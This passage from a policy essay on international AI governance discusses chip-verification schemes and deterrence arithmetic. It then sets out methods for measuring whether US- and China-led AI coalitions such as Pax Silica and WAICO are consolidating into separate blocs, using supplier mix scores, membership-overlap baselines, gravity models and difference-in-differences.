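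*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check a country's declared chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of whatever model was in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the recorded runs had produced those models.

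Random checks need only a small sample. If one declared chip in 100 had taken part in a forbidden run, and inspections reliably detected this, checking 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). But if the forbidden run used only undeclared chips, checking every declared chip would find nothing. Shavit's scheme therefore also requires inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards.

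Chip controls could make China's AI development harder to monitor. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry. The American government can count the chips NVIDIA sells but needs Beijing's help to count those made in Chinese factories. Limits on renting chips abroad may have a similar effect. A data-centre operator in Malaysia can record what its Chinese customers do, but foreign inspectors have no access to that work once it moves to China.

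Other methods could fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several together would make deception harder, because a government would have to evade the equipment and also keep hundreds of engineers quiet. Much of the equipment still needs development, and both sides would have to be sure it contained no hidden means of spying.

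Verification does not have to be perfect if cheating has a cost. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *L* what a member loses if the others catch it, and *g* what it gains by cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*dL* > *g*

If a member would gain 4 by cheating and lose 10 if caught, a detection chance above 40 percent is enough to deter it. If it would lose only 5, the chance must exceed 80 percent. A country already cut off from chips and models has less to lose, so a club that gives China few benefits needs better inspections than one that gives it many. Detection must also come early, because the other members have no useful response once a rival has gained a decisive advantage.

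Before the United States and China could share binding limits on training, each would need good evidence that the other had no undeclared group of chips large enough to break the limits and had not used its declared chips to break them. Inspectors would have to obtain this evidence without taking the model weights, and in time to stop a violation. They would not have to prove that every permitted model was safe, which no government can yet do even for domestic models. A club that began with incident warnings and shared tests could operate with much less evidence, and its members could meanwhile try out inspection methods on data centres that neither side considers secret.

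## How to detect that blocs are consolidating

To show that a safety club had consolidated rival blocs, a researcher would have to show that the blocs had grown more separate and that the club's conditions, rather than chip controls or tariffs, were the cause. No coalition has strict safety conditions yet, so for now researchers can only record how separate the blocs already are. They will need that baseline to tell whether a club later changes anything.

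### A measure for each feature

Each of the four features of consolidation needs its own measure:

| Feature | Measure | Data | Baseline | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | States in both coalitions; terms that restrict other memberships | Official lists and published texts | Overlap expected from region and alliances | Some states never got an invitation |
| Suppliers | American and Chinese shares of a country's chips, cloud services and models | Customs records, government contracts, company surveys | The same shares before any offer of access | Chips often travel through third countries |
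| Rules | Pairs of countries that accept each other's AI test results | Agreements between regulators and testing bodies | Pairs that do so today | A regulator may accept results on paper and still repeat the tests |
| Links | Trade, investment, joint research, shared testing and incident warnings across the divide | Trade and investment statistics, research databases, government notices | The same links inside each camp | Few warnings may mean few incidents or little honesty |

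Worldwide totals cannot replace the country figures because they can stay the same while countries move toward different suppliers. Suppose two countries spend the same amount on AI, and each buys 60 percent from American companies and 40 percent from Chinese ones. Later, one buys only American AI, and the other buys 20 percent American and 80 percent Chinese. Their combined shares are still 60 percent American and 40 percent Chinese.

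A simple score for tracking consolidation is twice the smaller of a country's US and Chinese technology percentage shares, so an even mix scores 100 and complete reliance on one side scores 0. If two countries each start with a 60/40 split, both score 80. If one then relies entirely on one side and the other moves to an 80/20 split, they score 0 and 40, and the average falls from 80 to 20. Chips, cloud services and models need separate scores, since a country can depend on NVIDIA for all its chips and still run mostly Chinese models.

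Model use is the hardest part to measure by country, because download counts are global totals. Government contracts would be better evidence because they name the buyer and usually the supplier, though they don't show which models private companies use.

### Reading the terms of membership

Terms that restrict other memberships are easy to miss. The draft American letter about Pax Silica warned governments off "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* points out that the letter named neither China nor WAICO. A search for either name would have missed the warning.

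Trackers can also make an agreement look stricter than it is. Digital Policy Alert's *The United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands* files the Pax Silica Declaration under "export licensing requirement", although the Declaration is non-binding and creates no licences. Anyone who counted such entries would mistake a promise to coordinate for a trade restriction.

Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reported that joining WAICO does not affect a state's cooperation with third parties. This statement to the press may not bind anyone, so a researcher should also record what Beijing does when a member works closely with Washington.

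Exclusivity can differ between industries too. In January, before WAICO existed, an interviewer asked Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, about countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan. He said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A single yes-or-no entry for exclusivity would not show that a coalition was stricter about data centres than about uranium.

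### Shared tests and other links

Researchers should record whether countries use the same test separately from whether they trust each other's results, since countries can do the first without the second. One possible common test is ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard that Singapore has promoted. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard makes test results easier to reproduce and compare. Both American and Chinese experts work in the international bodies that write such standards.

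*5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that South Korea's standards agency signed a pact on AI standards in June 2026 with its counterparts in Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada. None of the five countries was a founding member of WAICO. The pact will strengthen one bloc if the five come to accept only each other's test results, but it will connect the two blocs if they later accept results from Indonesia or Kazakhstan as well.

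Some AI safety testing already includes experts from both blocs. Singapore organised an exercise in which experts tried to make advanced models misbehave in the languages and cultures of the region. *Strengthening global AI safety*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, lists participants from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, China, India, Japan and South Korea. If either the Chinese or the Japanese experts stopped taking part in later rounds, that would be a small but clear sign that the blocs were separating.

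### How many members should the two coalitions share?

In August 2026, Pax Silica and WAICO were known to share only one member, Kazakhstan. By comparison, if two coalitions of 27 and 37 members were picked at random from the UN's 193 states, each of the 27 would have a 37 in 193 chance of also being in the other coalition, so the two would share about 5.2 members on average.

The figure of 27 is slightly too high because it includes the EU, which is not one of the 193 states. Without the EU, there are 26 states and the expected overlap is 5.0. The 26 include the Netherlands, which took part in the launch as a non-signing partner. ITIF's lower count of 25 signatories would mean 24 states if the EU is one of them.

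Counts of WAICO's members range from 37, on SESEC's list, to 39. Across all these counts, the overlap expected by chance stays between 4.6 and 5.3 members. If two clubs of 26 and 37 members were drawn at random, they would share one member or none only about 2 percent of the time.

That looks like strong evidence of two camps, but governments do not choose at random. Geography explains little of the result, even though WAICO has 13 African members and Pax Silica has none. Calculating the expected overlap separately for each region and adding the results still gives 4.6, because both coalitions recruited heavily in Asia.

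Alliances explain much more. Of Pax Silica's 26 states, 14 belong to NATO or are American treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific. They were never likely to join a Chinese-led organisation in its first months. Washington, for its part, would hardly invite China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The last row of the table leaves out all of NATO, five other allies (Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand) and those five rivals:

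| Baseline | Pax Silica states | WAICO states | Expected overlap | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all states | 26 | 37 | 5.0 | 2% |
| Random choice within each region | 26 | 37 | 4.6 | 2% |
| The same, without long-standing allies and rivals | 12 | 33 | 2.8 | 16% |

Among the remaining states, an overlap of one is lower than expected but could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent split therefore reflects decades-old alliances and hostilities. These are part of the division between blocs, but they cannot be evidence that the division is growing.

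The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an older body that Canada and France proposed and the OECD hosts, had 28 member states before it merged with the OECD's own AI group in 2024. It was about the same size as Pax Silica and also included the United States and many of its allies, but it was not set up to reduce dependence on China. Three of those 28 states, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have joined WAICO, compared with one member of Pax Silica. Critics of exclusive coalitions would expect a difference in this direction, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

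Singapore could soon change the number of countries in both coalitions. On 9 September, its government told parliament that it had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China, according to the ministry for digital development (MDDI, 2026). Some online lists now show Singapore in both coalitions, although RUSI's count in late October did not. An overlap of two would not be unusual under the last baseline, in which the probability of two or fewer is about 42 percent.

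Singapore's membership in WAICO would still be more informative than Kazakhstan's, because Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. If Washington let such a close partner stay in WAICO, other governments would have good reason to ignore the threat in the draft letter. Analysts quoted in 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) warn that joining could instead expose Singapore to American technology sanctions.

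For these reasons, changes in the overlap will be more useful than its level. A researcher should record each invitation, entry, refusal and departure, with its date and the reason the government gave. If Kazakhstan left WAICO a month after Washington made a chip licence conditional on its leaving, that would be stronger evidence of consolidation than any calculation across 193 states.

### How economists measure fragmentation

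Trade economists have a better-developed way to set a baseline. Germany trades more with France than with New Zealand because France is larger and closer, and politics has little to do with it. A gravity model predicts trade from such facts. In its simplest form,

*T* = *G* × *Y*₁*Y*₂ / *D*

where *T* is trade between two countries, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the sizes of their economies, *D* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Modern versions estimate from data how strongly size and distance matter. They also allow for features that affect all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession, and for lasting features of each pair, such as a common language.

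Economists test for fragmentation by sorting countries into political camps, often by how they vote at the UN. They then check whether, after a given event, trade between camps fell further below what a trade model predicts than trade within camps did.

*Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, 2024) applied this method to the period after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Trade between a US-leaning and a China-leaning camp fell by about 12 percent relative to trade within the camps, and direct investment by about 20 percent. The World Trade Organization's *Is the Global Economy Fragmenting?* (Blanga-Gubbay and Rubínová, 2023) found a smaller effect, with trade between its two camps growing 4 to 6 percent more slowly than trade within them. Both studies predate the American tariffs of 2025, so neither measures the present gap.

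These effects are relative, so trade between the camps could reach a record high even as they drifted apart. If trade within the camps grew by 15 percent, a 12 percent shortfall would still leave trade between them about 1 percent higher than before (1.15 × 0.88 ≈ 1.01).

Gopinath and colleagues also found that some non-aligned countries were becoming "connectors". A Chinese company might send parts to Vietnam or Mexico, for example, where a factory assembles them for American buyers. Direct US-China trade shrinks while indirect trade grows, so a model that includes only direct trade exaggerates the separation.

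### What a gravity model for AI would need

An AI version could not rely on customs data alone. International trade codes group AI chips with other processors and AI servers with ordinary computers. Shipments through hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia hide where the chips end up. Cloud services do not pass through customs and free models have no price, so a ministry could switch from OpenAI to Kimi without any Chinese export appearing in the statistics.

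Researchers would need four kinds of data for each country and year: the number of advanced chips installed, the owners of the data centres, spending on foreign cloud services, and the models that large organisations use. Governments already have some of this information, because American export licences record the intended buyers of chips. A safety club's inspectors would also learn which models its members run.

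Distance would matter less for AI than it does for steel, and language, electricity prices and network speed probably predict AI use better. Researchers would also have to sort countries into camps using UN votes or alliances from before the club existed. If they used club membership instead, every member that bought American chips as part of the deal would look like evidence of a split.

The biggest difficulty is that AI chips and models come from few suppliers. Gravity models work well for trade in general because nearly every country exports something to many others. But American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American and Chinese developers produce most of the leading AI models. With so few exporters, one decision in Washington can outweigh everything else in the data. The mix score for each importing country is therefore likely to be more useful at first,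 and a gravity model can be reserved for investment and joint research, which involve many more countries.

### Separating the effect of a safety condition

Even a good measure of separation is not evidence of what caused it. The best available method for identifying the cause is difference-in-differences, which compares states that were offered safety-conditioned access with similar states that were not, before and after the condition took effect.

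Suppose a club offers chips to 15 states on condition that they license and test large models. Researchers match each of them with a state of similar income, region, voting record at the UN and past mix of suppliers. They then follow the Chinese share of new government AI contracts, with these invented results:

| Group | Before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States offered access | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
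| Similar states not offered access | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Difference | | | −7 points |

Something other than the offer, perhaps a chip shortage in China, reduced the Chinese share by 5 points everywhere. The offer accounts for at most the other 7 points. Without the second group for comparison, a critic would blame the club for the whole 12-point drop.

The comparison is fair only if the Chinese share would have changed in the same way in both groups without the offer. Researchers can partly check this by looking at the years before the offer. If the share was already falling faster in the first group, the club was probably recruiting states that were moving towards the United States anyway. This is a serious problem because Washington has given easier access to states that supported it in other ways.

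A published pass mark would help researchers isolate the effect of club access. If the club scored each state's regulator out of 100 and admitted those with at least 70, states scoring 69 and 71 would be nearly alike except for their access. Comparing them would come close to an experiment, though few states would fall so near the line. Admitting regions in a fixed order would also help, because researchers could compare countries already admitted with those still waiting.

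An offer may also affect states that do not receive it. If excluded states turned to China, the Chinese share in the comparison group would rise and distort the result. The comparison should therefore separate states that applied and were rejected from states the club had not yet considered. If the Chinese share rose only among the rejected states, exclusion would be the likely reason.

If a club bundled safety tests with a ban on Chinese suppliers, it would also be unclear which of them produced the 7 points. In the participation rule, the tests raise the cost of the standard (*k*) and the ban raises exclusivity (*λ*). Researchers could separate the two effects only if some members faced the tests without the ban, or if the club introduced the tests and the ban at different times. Founders who wanted an honest evaluation could easily arrange this in advance.

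### Chip controls and tariffs as rival explanations

The blocs can grow further apart even when no government has adopted a safety rule. In November 2026, the United States tightened limits on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A Malaysian operator that lost its Chinese customers might replace them with American ones. Malaysia's investment links would then shift from China towards the United States, as they might if it had joined a safety club.

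Controls can also shift a country's chip mix towards China, since a country that cannot get an American licence may buy Huawei chips instead. Tariffs affect trade more broadly, since they can reduce shipments of AI servers along with furniture and shoes.

Three comparisons help tell these causes apart. The first is of dates. A safety condition introduced years later cannot have caused a change that began in October 2022, when Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Supplier data should therefore start no later than 2021.

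Another comparison is between products. A safety condition on advanced models should affect those models and the systems built on them, but not office computers. If the Chinese share of AI contracts fell by 12 points and the Chinese share of office computer contracts fell by 10, tariffs or general hostility would explain most of the drop in the AI share.

Finally, researchers can apply the earlier admission test to models instead of states. If governments stopped buying Chinese models that had passed the safety tests but kept buying untested American ones, they would be applying a political condition.

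### Signs to watch for

Some events would be informative long before there was enough data for a statistical study. These would favour the view that safety conditions harden the split:

- A state leaves one coalition soon after the other introduces a safety condition, and gives that condition as its reason.
- States that failed the club's test move new data centres to Chinese suppliers, while similar states that never applied do not.
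- WAICO creates its own safety certificate, and its members stop accepting the club's.
- Chinese developers withdraw from joint testing after the club begins to use the results to deny access.

These would favour the view that conditions spread common rules:

- A state adopts the club's tests while it is still outside, and keeps its Chinese suppliers after it joins.
- Moonshot or another Chinese developer submits a model to a test the club recognises, and members buy the model after it passes.
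- A laboratory in a WAICO country wins approval to certify models for the club.
- The club suspends an American ally that fails, and a state friendly to China then applies.

If Brazil and Indonesia adopted the club's tests while Pakistan and Russia built a separate system, the average of their mix scores could stay the same even though countries were leaving the middle. Researchers should therefore publish each country's score as well as the average.
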